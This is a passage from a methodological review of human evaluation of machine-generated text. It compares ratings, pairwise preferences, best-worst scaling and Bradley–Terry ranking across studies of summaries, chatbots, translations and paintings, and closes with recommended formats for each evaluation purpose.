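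People seem to be less sure of their slight preferences. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated a total of 75 comparisons of chatbot answers after three days, without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer again in 73.9% of the 46 cases they had first marked "much better" and in 58.6% of the 29 they had marked "slightly better". The difference is in the expected direction, but its size is very uncertain with so few cases.

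Annotators also find it hard to agree on the strength of a preference. In Wang and colleagues' data, agreement was 0.489 on a version of kappa that penalizes larger disagreements more. It rose to 0.878 after the researchers kept only the three most similar answers for each pair and dropped pairs where those three were still far apart or averaged to a draw. This filtering is reasonable for preparing training data, which was their purpose, but it would be a mistake in an evaluation, because the pairs that annotators disagree about are part of the evidence that two systems are close.

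### Which text comes first

Annotators may favour a text because of where it appears. Suppose 10% of answers go to the right-hand text whatever its quality, and system A would otherwise win 70% of comparisons. A then wins 73% if it is always on the right and 63% if it is always on the left. If it is on the right half the time, it wins 68%. Alternating the sides removes the unfair advantage but leaves the win rate slightly too close to 50%.

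It is unclear how strong this bias is in people. Wang and colleagues' annotators preferred the second answer in 41.6% of pairs and the first in 36.5%. They may have favoured what they read last, or stronger models may have written more of the second answers. The annotators' separate ratings of helpfulness showed a similar gap (39.3% against 33.9%), which fits the explanation that stronger models wrote more of the second answers. But the annotators saw both answers while rating, so the order could have affected the ratings too.

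The obvious way to test for order bias is to show someone the same pair again in reverse order. *FiRE* (2026), which presents a method for evaluating translations, avoids this because annotators might remember the pair. Giving each order to a different group of annotators solves that problem, but it measures only the average bias, not each person's. Another check is to put the same system on both sides. When Li and colleagues did this for three of their questions, the votes were close to 50–50.

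### Picking the best and worst of several

With more than two systems, an annotator can read the article once and judge several summaries together. In best-worst scaling, naming the best and worst of four texts settles five of the six pairs: the best beats the other three, and the worst also loses to the two in the middle. Only the order of the middle two remains unknown. Each text or system $i$ then gets a score between −1 and 1:

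$$\text{score}(i) = \frac{\text{times best} - \text{times worst}}{\text{times shown}}$$

In the 2022 study of news summaries, three annotators per article picked the best and worst of three systems and could name more than one for each. A system's score is the share of articles on which the majority voted it best, minus the share on which the majority voted it worst. On CNN articles, GPT-3 was voted best 58% of the time and worst 9%, for a score of 0.49. BRIO, a model trained on news summaries, scored 0.12 (36% best, 24% worst), and T0, a model trained on many kinds of task, scored −0.59. On BBC articles, T0 ranked above BRIO. GPT-3 clearly ranked first on both sets, but all three annotators picked it as best for fewer than 30% of the articles.

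The best-known evidence for best-worst scaling comes from words and short phrases rather than whole texts. In *Best-Worst Scaling More Reliable than Rating Scales*, Kiritchenko and Mohammad (2017) collected judgements of how positive or negative 3,207 such terms are. They split the answers randomly in half, scored the terms from each half and correlated the two rankings. With about 32,000 answers in each half, the correlation was 0.98 for best-worst scaling and 0.95 for a nine-point scale. Best-worst scaling reached 0.95 with 30% as many answers. However, they counted a choice among four terms as one answer, the same as a rating of one term. That is reasonable for single words, but reading four summaries takes much longer than reading one.

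The advantage is less consistent for whole summaries. *Investigating Crowdsourcing Protocols for Evaluating the Factual Consistency of Summaries* (2021) compares the split-half reliability of ratings and best-worst scaling on two sets of news articles. On the CNN and Daily Mail set, best-worst scaling scored 0.88 and ratings 0.46. On XSum, where summaries are one sentence long, ratings were slightly ahead, at 0.93 against 0.90.

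Asking annotators to rank texts, instead of only picking the best one, can make the task harder. In *A Pilot Study on Annotation Interfaces for Summary Comparisons*, Gooding, Werner and Cărbune (2023) had six trained annotators pick the best of five summaries, and later rank as many of the top summaries as they liked. Their average kappa for the best summary fell from 0.59 to 0.46. But the ranking task also came with a new interface, after six months with the old one, and kappa had recovered to 0.52 by the last 100 annotations. The ranking itself may therefore account for only part of the drop.

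### From votes to strengths

The simplest method ranks systems by win rate, but a system's win rate depends on its opponents. Suppose A beats B in 60 of 100 comparisons, and B beats C in 210 of 300. B has won 250 of its 400 comparisons, or 62.5%, and A has won 60%. B therefore ranks first although it lost to A, because most of its comparisons were against C, the weakest system.

The Bradley–Terry model corrects for this by giving each system a positive strength $v$ and predicting win rates from the strengths:

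$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{v_A}{v_A + v_B}$$

Only the ratios between strengths matter. In the example, strengths of 21 for A, 14 for B and 6 for C fit the votes exactly, since 21/35 is 60% and 14/20 is 70%. No votes compared A with C, but the model predicts that A would beat C in 21/27, or 77.8%, of comparisons. Multiplying A's odds against B (1.5 to 1) by B's odds against C (2.33 to 1) gives the same result, 3.5 to 1 for A against C. Evaluators therefore don't need to collect votes on every pair of systems.

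With more systems, a computer has to find the strengths. Zopf (2018), in *Estimating Summary Quality with Pairwise Preferences*, describes a procedure that dates back to 1929. It starts with equal strengths and repeatedly updates each one:

$$v_i \leftarrow \frac{W_i}{\sum_{j \ne i} \dfrac{n_{ij}}{v_i + v_j}}$$

Here $W_i$ is the number of comparisons system $i$ has won, and $n_{ij}$ is the number of comparisons between $i$ and $j$. The program rescales the strengths after each round and stops when they no longer change. Strengths of 21, 14 and 6 are stable. For A, the formula gives 60/(100/35), which is 21 again. Zopf applied the model to sentences instead of systems. People chose which of two sentences from the source documents contained more important information, and a summary scored well if its sentences resembled the highest-ranked ones.

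Chatbot Arena also ranks chatbots by a rescaled Bradley–Terry strength, which replaced the Elo ratings used in chess (*The Leaderboard Illusion*, 2025). The model can be wrong because giving each system a single number forces the odds to multiply, as in the example. If direct comparisons showed A beating C only 55% of the time, no set of strengths could fit all three results. *Similar Models, Broken Odds* (2026) reports that the assumption behind this rule, known as Luce's axiom, fails in Chatbot Arena for similar models. Some versions of the model add terms for facets such as length, which may help when the cause of the poor fit is known. It is sensible to collect direct votes on a few of the pairs that the model only predicts.

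The basic model has no place for ties. A common shortcut counts each one as half a win and half a loss. An alternative is Davidson's model, one of two extensions covered in *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots* (2024), which estimates an extra parameter $\nu$ for how readily people declare a tie:

$$P(\text{tie}) = \frac{\nu\sqrt{v_A v_B}}{v_A + v_B + \nu\sqrt{v_A v_B}}$$

With $\nu = 1$, two equal systems tie a third of the time. A and C, with strengths of 21 and 6, still tie 29% of the time. Ties are thus only slightly rarer between unequal systems, which is close to what Tang and colleagues observed. The formula leaves out the difficulty of the question, which they found more important.

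### When the counting method decides the winner

Two reasonable methods can produce different winners even when the votes are complete and free of errors. For example, three annotators might rank the systems A, B, C, while two rank them B, C, A. The Borda count gives a system one point for every system ranked below it, so each annotator gives 2, 1 and 0 points.

| System | Votes in head-to-head comparisons | Borda points |
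|---|---|---|
| A | 3 of 5 against B, 3 of 5 against C | 6 |
| B | 2 of 5 against A, 5 of 5 against C | 7 |
| C | 2 of 5 against A, 0 of 5 against B | 2 |

A beats both of the others, so it is the Condorcet winner, but B has the most Borda points. A system's Borda points equal the number of pairwise votes it wins, so counting wins also puts B first. The Bradley–Terry model does too, because it ranks systems by their number of wins whenever annotators compare every pair equally often. Fitted to these votes, it predicts that B would beat A 58% of the time, although A won 60% of their comparisons.

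Both A and B are reasonable answers. Three of the five annotators like A best, but the other two like it least, while nobody ranks B below second. A company that has to give everyone the same summarizer might well prefer B. But only A supports the claim that most people prefer the winner to each alternative.

Sometimes no Condorcet winner exists. If three annotators rank three systems as A > B > C, B > C > A and C > A > B, a majority of two to one prefers A to B, another prefers B to C, and another prefers C to A. Each annotator is consistent, but the group's preferences form a cycle. Borda gives every system 3 points and Bradley–Terry gives them equal strengths, the same result as if nobody could tell the systems apart. In less symmetrical cases, Bradley–Terry forces a cycle into a single order, and the resulting ranking may be unstable, as *Prompt Perturbation for Reliable LLM Evaluation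 over Comparison Graphs* (2026) points out.

Cycles are possible but may not be common at the top of a ranking. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) estimates that about 6% of possible mixtures of opinion about three responses produce a cycle. The estimate treats every mixture as equally likely, which is unrealistic. *Cost-Aware Best-LLM Identification using Dueling Feedback* (2026) analyses a set of Chatbot Arena votes in which GPT-4 beat every other selected model head-to-head, even though the votes violated stricter consistency assumptions. An evaluator can look for cycles in the table of head-to-head results before fitting any model. Some cycles will be noise, especially when a few votes would reverse one of the majorities.

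### A system that usually wins and sometimes fails badly

Ethayarajh and Jurafsky raise a more basic objection to counting wins. People may prefer system Y to system X even if X wins most comparisons, because X sometimes fails catastrophically. Suppose X writes slightly smoother summaries than Y on 90 articles out of 100, but on the other ten it invents serious news, such as the permanent closure of the swimming pool. X's win rate is 90%, but a newspaper would probably choose Y.

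Recording the strength of preference can still give too little weight to severe failures. Suppose X is slightly better than Y on 90 articles and much worse on 10. If "slightly better" counts 1 and "much better" counts 3, X gains 90 points and loses only 30. Ratings have the same weakness. If X gets a 5 on the 90 articles and a 1 on the other 10, while Y always gets a 4, X still has the higher average, 4.6 against 4.0. Any scale with a fixed bottom limits how much a severe failure can count. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky make a similar argument about offensive text, which can make a chatbot unusable however good its other answers are. The evaluator could give severe failures a larger penalty, but would then have to decide how many slightly smoother summaries make up for one false story.

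### Asking about the systems themselves

Ethayarajh and Jurafsky's own solution is to leave that decision to the annotators. In system-level probabilistic assessment, people read several texts from each system and then judge the systems as wholes. To compare X and Y, the evaluator takes these steps:

1. Recruit many different people who resemble the intended readers. Give each of them several randomly drawn inputs, with one text from each system for every input.
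2. Ask how likely it is, from 0% to 100%, that X is a better writer than Y, judging by what they have read.
3. Optionally, also ask how likely it is that Y is better than X, and exclude anyone whose two answers add up to more than 110%.
4. Average the answers and use a t-test to check whether the result differs from 50%.

An annotator who won't accept even one terrible text can answer 5%, and another who cares only about typical quality can answer 80%, without either having to score how bad a text is.

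In 2022 they tested the method on short stories written by a human and by four sizes of GPT-3 (ada, babbage, curie and davinci, from smallest to largest). They recruited 100 crowd workers and kept 90. Each worker read 25 stories, one by each of the five writers for each of five prompts, and was not told which writer was human. The workers gave a probability for each of five pairs of writers and also rated one story by each writer from 1 to 5. The table shows in brackets the strictest significance level (10%, 5% or 1%) that each result met.

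| First writer vs second | Expected result | Average stated chance that the first is better | Gap in average rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada vs human | Human better | 42.0% (10%) | −0.82 (1%) |
| babbage vs ada | babbage better | 68.8% (1%) | +0.64 (1%) |
| curie vs babbage | curie better | 63.0% (1%) | +0.32 (none) |
| davinci vs curie | davinci better | 57.5% (1%) | +0.24 (none) |
| human vs davinci | No difference | 54.4% (none) | −0.39 (10%) |

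At the 10% significance level, the probabilities recovered all five expected results and the ratings only two. At the more usual 5% level, the probabilities lose the first result and the ratings gain the last, which makes the count four to three. In both cases where the ratings missed a difference between GPT-3 models, the difference was still in the right direction.

The comparison was also somewhat unfair to the ratings, because the workers rated only the first story by each writer but stated their probabilities after reading five. Ratings of all five might have done better. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky argue that a lack of data can't explain the failure, because they calculate that their tests had almost perfect power to detect gaps of the observed size. But two gaps were not significant, which is hard to reconcile with that calculation.

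The expected answers are partly assumptions. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky assumed that larger GPT-3 models write better stories, which is probably true, but the experiment did not check it. They expected people to prefer the human stories to ada's because earlier research had found that readers could distinguish human text from that of GPT-2, a model only a little smaller than ada. They expected no difference between the human stories and davinci's because readers in the same research could not tell davinci's text from human text. But the ratings that favoured davinci may have been right, since readers can like one text better than another without knowing who wrote either. The davinci model in the experiment was also newer than the one in that research, and some human stories may have lost their endings because Ethayarajh and Jurafsky shortened those that ran longer than the machine-written ones.

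The method also has limits that a better experiment would not remove. An average of 69% measures how confident people are, not how often babbage wins or how much better its stories are, and this confidence depends on how much people have read. In a second experiment, with generated images, annotators were oddly confident after seeing only one example, but otherwise became more certain as they saw more. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky recommend at least four examples from each system. Some annotators also struggle with probabilities. Of the 60 people recruited for the image experiment, only 29 remained after the researchers excluded those who gave contradictory answers or broke other rules.

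Five texts per system are also too few to reveal rare failures. If X fails on 10% of articles, 59% of annotators will see no failure in five summaries, so they can't take the problem into account. If it fails on 1%, 95% will see none. An evaluator who worries about such failures should probably count them separately on several hundred texts, since even 100 summaries have a 37% chance of missing a failure that occurs 1% of the time.

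## Choosing between ratings and comparisons

Most teams have the resources for only one main format. Several researchers have had people judge the same material in both, so teams can base the choice on experiments as well as on arguments about rounding and strictness. Annotators may agree more or work faster in one format. One format may also be more sensitive, so that the same amount of work separates more of the systems that really differ, or more valid, so that its answers come closer to the quality the evaluator wants to measure. Most of the experiments concentrate on agreement, which is easy to calculate but is not what someone choosing a summarizer needs most.

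### Agreement

In *Comparing Rating Scales and Preference Judgements in Language Evaluation* (2010), Belz and Kow had people judge the fluency and clarity of three kinds of computer-written text: Wikipedia introductions in which a program had chosen how to refer to people, wind forecasts for offshore oil rigs, and phrases that pick out one face or piece of furniture among several, such as "the small blue fan". One group rated texts one at a time. Another saw two texts together and moved a slider towards the better one, further for a stronger preference.

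Steen and Markert used 100 news articles, each with five summaries, four by systems and one by a person. Crowd workers either rated each summary from 1 to 7 or ranked all five from best to worst, without ties. In *Investigating Crowdsourcing Protocols for Evaluating the Factual Consistency of Summaries*, workers judged how well four systems' summaries matched the article, either by rating them from 1 to 5 or by picking the best and worst of the four.

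*Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment* (Song, Riley and colleagues, 2025) compares three ways for professional translators to judge translations: marking errors in one translation at a time, marking errors in two translations side by side, and choosing the better of two without marking errors. The same three translators judged a given translation in every format.

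The most recent experiment, reported in *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (Zhao, Lin and colleagues, 2026), used paintings rather than text. Fifteen specialists judged 150 Chinese paintings on brush technique, colour, composition, artistic conception and overall quality. Each rated 50 paintings from 1 to 5 and later compared 612 pairs of them.

The table shows how much annotators agreed. Kendall's W measures, on a scale from 0 to 1, how similarly several people rank the same things. The measures are not comparable, so only the two figures within a row should be compared. For translation, the table leaves out side-by-side error marking.

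| What people judged | Measure | Ratings or single marking | Comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| References to people, clarity | Kendall's W | 0.54 | 0.72 |
| References to people, fluency | Kendall's W | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| Wind forecasts, clarity | Kendall's W | 0.50 | 0.63 |
| Wind forecasts, fluency | Kendall's W | 0.53 | 0.54 |
| Identifying phrases, clarity | Kendall's W | 0.47 | 0.57 |
| Identifying phrases, fluency | Kendall's W | 0.68 | 0.65 |
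| News summaries, coherence | Krippendorff's alpha | 0.22 | 0.43 |
| News summaries, repetition | Krippendorff's alpha | 0.27 | 0.18 |
| CNN and Daily Mail summaries, factual consistency | Krippendorff's alpha | 0.04 | 0.16 |
| XSum summaries, factual consistency | Krippendorff's alpha | 0.22 | 0.25 |
| Chinese–English translation | Krippendorff's alpha | 0.22 | 0.24 |
| English–German translation | Krippendorff's alpha | 0.23 | 0.24 |
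| Paintings, all five qualities | Fleiss' kappa | 0.31 | 0.37 |

Comparisons do better than ratings in ten of the 13 rows. They helped most with clarity and coherence, which are hard to judge in a text seen alone. In the Wikipedia experiment, the systems appeared to differ less in clarity than in fluency when people rated them, but by similar amounts when people compared them. Belz and Kow conclude that people found clarity harder to rate. The results for paintings also fit this pattern, since the gain was largest for overall quality and artistic conception and smallest for colour.

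For repetition, ratings worked better than rankings. Most of the summaries had no repetition, so workers who had to rank five equally clean ones could only guess at the order, and some told Steen and Markert that the task was difficult. A ranking that allowed ties might have worked as well as the ratings.

Some of the gaps may be due to how the researchers calculated agreement. People match more easily on a choice with three possible answers than on a seven-point score, and the chance correction may not remove the whole difference. Song and colleagues and Zhao and colleagues avoided this by converting the marks and ratings into a winner or a tie for each pair. In those three rows, agreement is only 0.01 to 0.06 higher for comparisons. I therefore expect comparisons to raise agreement somewhat for most qualities, but not usually to double it.

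### Sensitivity to real differences

A format with higher annotator agreement does not always separate more systems. Steen and Markert found that ranking doubled agreement on coherence (measured by alpha) compared with rating, but both formats separated the same nine of the ten pairs of systems. The ratings were noisier, but averaging them over many annotators compensated for this.

Belz and Kow counted how many pairs of systems differed significantly:

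| Text and facet | Pairs of systems | Separated by ratings | Separated by comparisons | Judging rounds (ratings / comparisons) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| References to people, clarity | 45 | 19 | 26 | 300 / 300 |
| References to people, fluency | 45 | 27 | 24 | 300 / 300 |
| Wind forecasts, clarity | 55 | 24 | 34 | 484 / 1,210 |
| Wind forecasts, fluency | 55 | 23 | 32 | 484 / 1,210 |
| Identifying phrases, clarity | 28 | 7 | 19 | 896 / 3,136 |
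| Identifying phrases, fluency | 28 | 15 | 22 | 896 / 3,136 |

The large gains in the last four rows come from experiments that collected 2.5 to 3.5 times as many comparisons as ratings, and more data would separate more systems in any format. For the forecasts, the judges also differed, with university staff rating and linguistics students comparing. Only the Wikipedia experiment collected equal numbers of ratings and comparisons, and there comparisons separated seven more pairs of systems on clarity and three fewer on fluency. Even that test was not quite balanced, because people compared each system only with the human-written original.

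The factual consistency experiment provides better evidence that comparisons help when systems are close. Best-worst choices were much more reliable than ratings on the CNN and Daily Mail articles, where the four systems' average ratings were all between 3.86 and 4.02. On XSum, where the averages ranged from 2.79 to 3.43, best-worst choices had no such advantage. With only four systems, one swap in their ranking can change these reliability figures a lot.

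Song and colleagues chose pairs of translation systems that an automatic metric could not clearly tell apart. They warn that plain preferences may miss subtle differences, because annotators declared ties in 16–19% of cases, compared with 7% for single error marking. A tie does lose some information, but a small difference in error counts may be noise. In the paper's significance tests at the 5% level, plain preferences separated eight of the ten pairs, while each kind of error marking separated six. The formats agreed on the better system in nine pairs. In the tenth, both kinds of error marking significantly favoured one system, while preferences slightly favoured the other.

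### Speed

Song and colleagues' annotators spent about 60% less time per translation when they only stated a preference between two translations than when they marked errors in one translation at a time. Marking errors in two translations side by side took about 20% more time per translation than marking them one at a time. Because error marking is slow, the 60% saving doesn't show that choosing between two translations is faster than giving each a quick score.

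Annotators judging summaries spend much of their time reading the article. If that takes three minutes and each summary takes 20 seconds, an annotator needs 3 minutes 40 seconds to compare two summaries, and about the same to rate both in one sitting. Asking an easier question then saves little time. Rereading the article for each rating nearly doubles the time, but an evaluator can avoid this by assigning both summaries together.

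Comparisons can also take much longer than ratings in total, even when each one is quick. In Zhao and colleagues' study, specialists typically took 12–46 seconds to rate a painting and 21–28 seconds to compare a pair, but there were far more pairs than paintings, so comparing took 108 hours in all and rating about 7. Kendall's W, a measure of agreement, was 0.70 for the ratings and 0.80 for the comparisons.

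A fairer test would give both formats the same number of hours. One specialist's comparisons took about seven hours and produced a ranking that correlated at 0.86 with the whole panel's comparison ranking. Three specialists' ratings took about an hour and a half and produced a ranking that correlated at 0.91 with the whole panel's rating order. It is plausible that ratings were the better use of time, though these figures don't prove it because they use different reference rankings. The specialists may also not have needed all 612 pairs. When Zhao and colleagues tried smaller samples of a model's judgements, the ranking changed little even with far fewer pairs.

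Steen and Markert found that ranking summaries for coherence produced a reliable order of systems in less working time than rating them. For repetition, ranking was less efficient at first but caught up as annotators spent more time, because ranking five summaries took less work overall than rating them.

### Validity

High agreement may only mean that annotators take the same shortcut, such as choosing the smoother summary without opening the article. Comparisons could encourage this by drawing attention to the most visible difference between two texts. They also don't reveal errors that both texts share.

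Researchers need questions with known answers to test validity. In *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons*, Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2015) gave crowd workers five such tasks. Half the workers estimated numbers, such as a person's age, and the rest chose which of two items had the larger number. The researchers measured how often the direct choices were wrong and how often pairs of estimates implied the wrong order, counting equal estimates as half an error.

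| Task | Wrong, direct choice | Wrong, from two estimates | Median time, choices | Median time, estimates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Area of circles | 6% | 17% | 98 s | 181 s |
| Age of people in photographs | 13% | 17% | 31 s | 70 s |
| Distance between cities | 17% | 20% | 84 s | 144 s |
| Pitch of piano notes | 20% | 29% | 66 s | 134 s |
| Number of spelling mistakes | 40% | 42% | 316 s | 525 s |

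Direct choices were more accurate in all five tasks, so people don't seem to compare by estimating two numbers and subtracting. Comparing took less time overall, but the time per answer was probably about equal, because the workers who compared saw the same items in pairs and so would have given half as many answers.

Counting spelling mistakes is the task most like evaluating a text, and it had the smallest gain. Both groups did little better than guessing. Two further tasks had no true answers, so Shah and colleagues could measure only disagreement. Comparisons produced less disagreement than ratings for search results (31% against 35%) and slightly more for advertising slogans (44% against 42%).

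They also combined the answers of five workers at a time in three of the tasks. Comparisons gave a higher Kendall's τ with the true order in all three: 0.55 against 0.09 for distances, 0.51 against 0.30 for piano notes, and 0.28 against 0.13 for spelling. Comparisons also gave better estimates of the values themselves for distances and piano notes, but the two formats were almost equally accurate for spelling. An evaluator who only needs an order therefore has more reason to use comparisons than one who needs scores.

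There is less evidence on real judgements of quality. Zhao and colleagues had experts discuss paintings and sort them into good, medium and poor, then took one painting from each group. Comparisons put the three in the right order 92% of the time and ratings 86%. This is encouraging, but the right order was itself based on expert opinion. In the translation study, annotators marked more major accuracy errors in Chinese–English translations when they saw the translations side by side (3,027 against 2,120), while the total number of marked errors fell from 13,275 to 9,779. Some of the extra accuracy errors had previously been labelled as style or terminology errors, but a check of 50 segments also found many that annotators had missed before.

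### Less information but less noise

A direct comparison between two texts can be more informative than a pair of ratings, even though it has only two possible answers and ratings from 0 to 100 can also be turned into a preference. This is because differences between ratings can be noisier than direct comparisons, and the experiments above suggest that they often are.

Shah, Parekh and colleagues (2014), in *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?*, worked out how the two effects balance. Let $q_i$ be the true quality of system $i$. In their model, a rating is the true quality plus a random error, and a comparison depends on the true difference plus a random error:

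$$\text{rating} = q_i + \varepsilon_c, \qquad \text{choose } i \text{ over } j \text{ if } q_i - q_j + \varepsilon > 0$$

Both errors follow a normal distribution with mean zero. Their standard deviations are $\sigma_c$ for ratings and $\sigma$ for comparisons. An evaluator spreads $n$ judgements evenly over $d$ systems, or over all pairs of them. With the best method of estimation, the average squared error per system, in the worst case, is:

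$$\text{ratings: } \frac{\sigma_c^2\, d}{n} \qquad\qquad \text{comparisons: between } 0.0008\,\kappa\,\frac{\sigma^2 d}{n} \text{ and } \frac{5}{\kappa^2}\,\frac{\sigma^2 d}{n}$$

Here $\kappa = \Phi(2B/\sigma)\,(1 - \Phi(2B/\sigma))$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution and all qualities lie between $-B$ and $B$. The number $\kappa$ is small when some systems are so far apart in quality that nearly everyone prefers the same one, because those votes don't show how large the gap is.

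Both errors are proportional to $d/n$, so increasing the number of judgements $n$ does not by itself favour either format. The choice depends on the noise. Comparisons are certainly better if $5\sigma^2/\kappa^2 < \sigma_c^2$, and ratings are certainly better if $0.0008\,\kappa\,\sigma^2 > \sigma_c^2$.

The constants are too loose to guide a choice between ratings and comparisons in practice. With $B = 1$ and $\sigma = 1$, the first condition requires $\sigma_c$ to be above 100 and the second requires it to be below 0.004, so neither condition applies to values in between.

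A direct calculation for two nearly equal systems gives a usable threshold under the same model. With $n/2$ ratings each, the difference between their averages has a variance of $4\sigma_c^2/n$. With $n$ comparisons, the win rate has a variance of about $1/(4n)$. Near 50%, each point of true difference changes the win rate by $1/(\sigma\sqrt{2\pi})$, so the estimated difference has a variance of $\pi\sigma^2/(2n)$. Comparisons are more precise if:

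$$\frac{\pi\sigma^2}{2n} < \frac{4\sigma_c^2}{n}, \quad \text{that is, if } \sigma < 1.6\,\sigma_c$$

Suppose ratings on a scale from 0 to 100 have a noise of 20 points. With 400 ratings, the standard error of the difference between the two systems is 2.0 points. For comparisons it depends on their noise and on how many the evaluator can afford:

| Noise of one comparison | Standard error, 400 comparisons | Standard error, 200 comparisons |
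|---|---|---|
| 20 points | 1.3 | 1.8 |
| 30 points | 1.9 | 2.7 |
| 40 points | 2.5 | 3.5 |

The last column applies if a comparison takes twice as long as a rating, which lowers the threshold from 1.6 to 1.13 times the rating noise. Someone who compares by forming two separate impressions and subtracting them has a noise of $\sqrt{2}$, or 1.41, times the rating noise, so comparisons would be worse than ratings for the same working time. Comparisons are worth the extra reading only if people compare more accurately than this subtraction allows, as they did with circles and piano notes.

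The threshold also depends slightly on the number of systems, because ratings measure the systems' overall quality as well as their differences, while comparisons measure only the differences. Overall quality accounts for half of what ratings measure with two systems, but only a tenth with ten. For equal numbers of judgements, the threshold is therefore 1.6 with two systems and 1.19 with ten.

Shah and colleagues advise measuring the noise of both formats in a small trial with known answers. Summaries rarely have known answers, but an evaluator can approximate them by having several people rate the same texts and then having others compare them. If two texts' average ratings differ by 20 points and 84% of people choose the higher-rated one, the comparison noise is about 20 points, because $\Phi(1) = 0.84$. A few dozen pairs would give only a rough figure, but it would still be more useful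 than the general bounds.

The model assumes that errors are independent and of the same size for all annotators and texts. It ignores ties, differences in annotators' strictness, rounding and the limits of the rating scale, and it treats quality as a single number. Most of these omissions make ratings look better than they would be in practice. But if one annotator rates both systems' summaries of the same article, the effects of the annotator's strictness and the article's difficulty mostly cancel when one rating is subtracted from the other, which makes ratings more precise than the formula suggests.

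### When the two formats contradict each other

In *Peering Through Preferences*, Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023) collected ratings and preferences for 500 pairs of chatbot answers. They turned the ratings into preferences by checking which answer had the higher score, and found that the two formats gave different results for 59% of the pairs. The judgements came from two separate groups of 13 crowd workers, although Zhao and colleagues describe them as coming from the same annotators.

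Most of the 59% were not reversals:

| Result | Share of pairs |
|---|---|
| Same winner, or a tie in both formats | 41% |
| A tie in one format and a winner in the other | 45% |
| Opposite winners | 14% |

When neither format produced a tie, ratings and comparisons contradicted each other about a third of the time. That is still a lot, but disagreement between people could explain much of it. Bansal and colleagues compared a fourth worker's preferences with the majority of three others and found 62.7% agreement, giving half credit when only one side called a tie. By the same rule, agreement between the two formats is about 63%, so changing the format reduced agreement about as much as changing the person. Format could still have an effect, since two majorities should agree more often than a majority and one person do.

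They also asked people to rate two answers shown together. These ratings conflicted with the ratings of single answers on 58% of pairs, almost exactly as often as preferences did. Either people judge differently whenever they can see an alternative, or the judgements are so noisy that a second round of any kind would conflict with the first this often.

The translation study used the same people throughout. Marking errors in one translation at a time and simply choosing between two gave matching results for only 55% of pairs of translated segments, counting ties. Marking errors one at a time and marking them side by side matched for 63%. Yet the formats agreed on the better system in nine of ten cases. Contradictions about individual texts seem to largely cancel out when averaged over many texts, so they matter more for scoring each text reliably than for choosing a system.

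People may also focus on different qualities when they rate answers than when they compare them. Bansal and colleagues asked some annotators to explain their answers. In one case, annotators who compared two answers preferred one because it was dense and found the other dull, while annotators who rated them marked the dense answer down, saying it didn't follow the instructions. The paper's abstract describes the opposite pattern, with raters rewarding density and people who compare rewarding accuracy. The explanations suggest that the format can change which qualities count, but they don't show in which direction. Length was not the cause, since preferred and rejected answers were equally long on average.

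The format can also affect which system appears better. Bansal and colleagues built two versions of a chatbot that chose the best of 64 draft answers, one trained on ratings and the other on preferences. When people compared the answers with those of a reference model, the preference-trained version improved on the original chatbot by 11.2 percentage points and the rating-trained one by 5.3. When people rated the answers, the improvements were 4.3 and 5.0 points respectively. With 553 test questions, the reversal under ratings is too small to be meaningful, and even the larger gap under preferences could partly be due to chance. Still, a team using only one format would have formed a different impression of the two versions depending on which it chose.

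Findings about model judges may not apply to people. GPT-3.5 was inconsistent between ratings and comparisons about as often as people were, but for partly different reasons. Its ratings tied for 57% of pairs, compared with 41% for people's, because it gave most answers a 5 or 6 and hardly ever a 7. People gave many perfect scores. A format that helps a model judge avoid such habits may not help human annotators, whose habits differ.

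### Combining the formats

Some designs combine error marking with comparison. In side-by-side error marking, annotators mark the individual errors in two translations and can check one against the other. In the translation study, alpha was highest with this format, at 0.25 for Chinese–English and 0.36 for English–German. When both translations contained the same error, annotators marked it consistently 68% of the time for Chinese–English, up from 27%, and 79% for English–German, up from 45%. Annotators did the single marking in 2023 and the rest in 2024, so practice may account for part of the improvement. Consistency also rose for translations that annotators had not seen together, which could reflect either practice or a lasting effect of comparing.

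It takes less work to ask annotators how large the difference is. In the factual consistency experiment, annotators who had picked the best and worst summary also scored the gap between them on a three-point scale. Giving larger gaps more weight raised alpha from 0.16 to 0.29 on the CNN and Daily Mail summaries and from 0.25 to 0.31 on XSum. Extending the rating scale from five points to ten also helped, and on XSum it gave the most reliable system scores of all the versions. An evaluator who is unhappy with ratings should probably try a better scale before giving them up.

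Zhao and colleagues use preferences for the order and ratings for the scale. The method has four steps:

1. Have several experts rate every item from 1 to 5.
2. Choose up to two items near each of the levels 2, 3 and 4 on which the experts agree closely. These are the anchors.
3. Have the experts compare pairs, and estimate a strength $q$ for every item while pulling the anchors towards their rated levels.
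4. Convert the strengths into scores with a curve fitted to the anchors:

$$\text{score} = 1 + \frac{4}{1 + e^{-(aq + b)}}$$

The constants $a$ and $b$ set the spread and position of the scale. With $a = 1$ and $b = 0$, an item of strength 0 scores 3.0 and one of strength 1 scores 3.9. Two ways of estimating the strengths gave almost identical scores, with a correlation above 0.99, so the choice of method hardly matters. But both used the same anchors and votes, so their agreement doesn't show that the scores are right.

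The same idea should work for summaries. The ratings would add little time, since they took only 6% of the total for the paintings. They would also let the evaluator check whether the best system is good enough to use.

### A format for each purpose

Several of these recommendations rest on one or two experiments, so a pilot with both formats is worthwhile when the study is large.

| Purpose | Suggested format | Main caution |
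|---|---|---|
| Choose between two similar systems for a known use | Overall preference, with the use stated in the question | Check for shortcuts by including some pairs with a planted error |
| Rank a few systems on a vague quality such as coherence | Comparisons, or a ranking of all summaries of an article | Allow ties if many texts may be equally good |
| Measure a fault that most texts don't have, such as repetition | Ratings, or a count of the faults | A forced ranking of clean texts is mostly guesswork |
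| Find out what developers should fix | Ratings of separate facets, or error marking | Error marking is slow |
| Decide whether a system is good enough | Ratings with anchored scale points | Keep the set-up fixed, since scores depend on what else is on the screen |
| Score each text reliably | Ratings by several people per text | Formats often contradict each other on single texts |
| Evaluate many systems, or add new ones later | Ratings, with a shared calibration set | New annotators must rate some old texts |
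| Diagnose the differences between two close systems | Side-by-side error marking | Takes about 20% longer than single marking |
| Obtain both a precise order and meaningful scores | Preferences anchored by ratings | The order costs far more than the anchors |

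## When people weigh qualities differently

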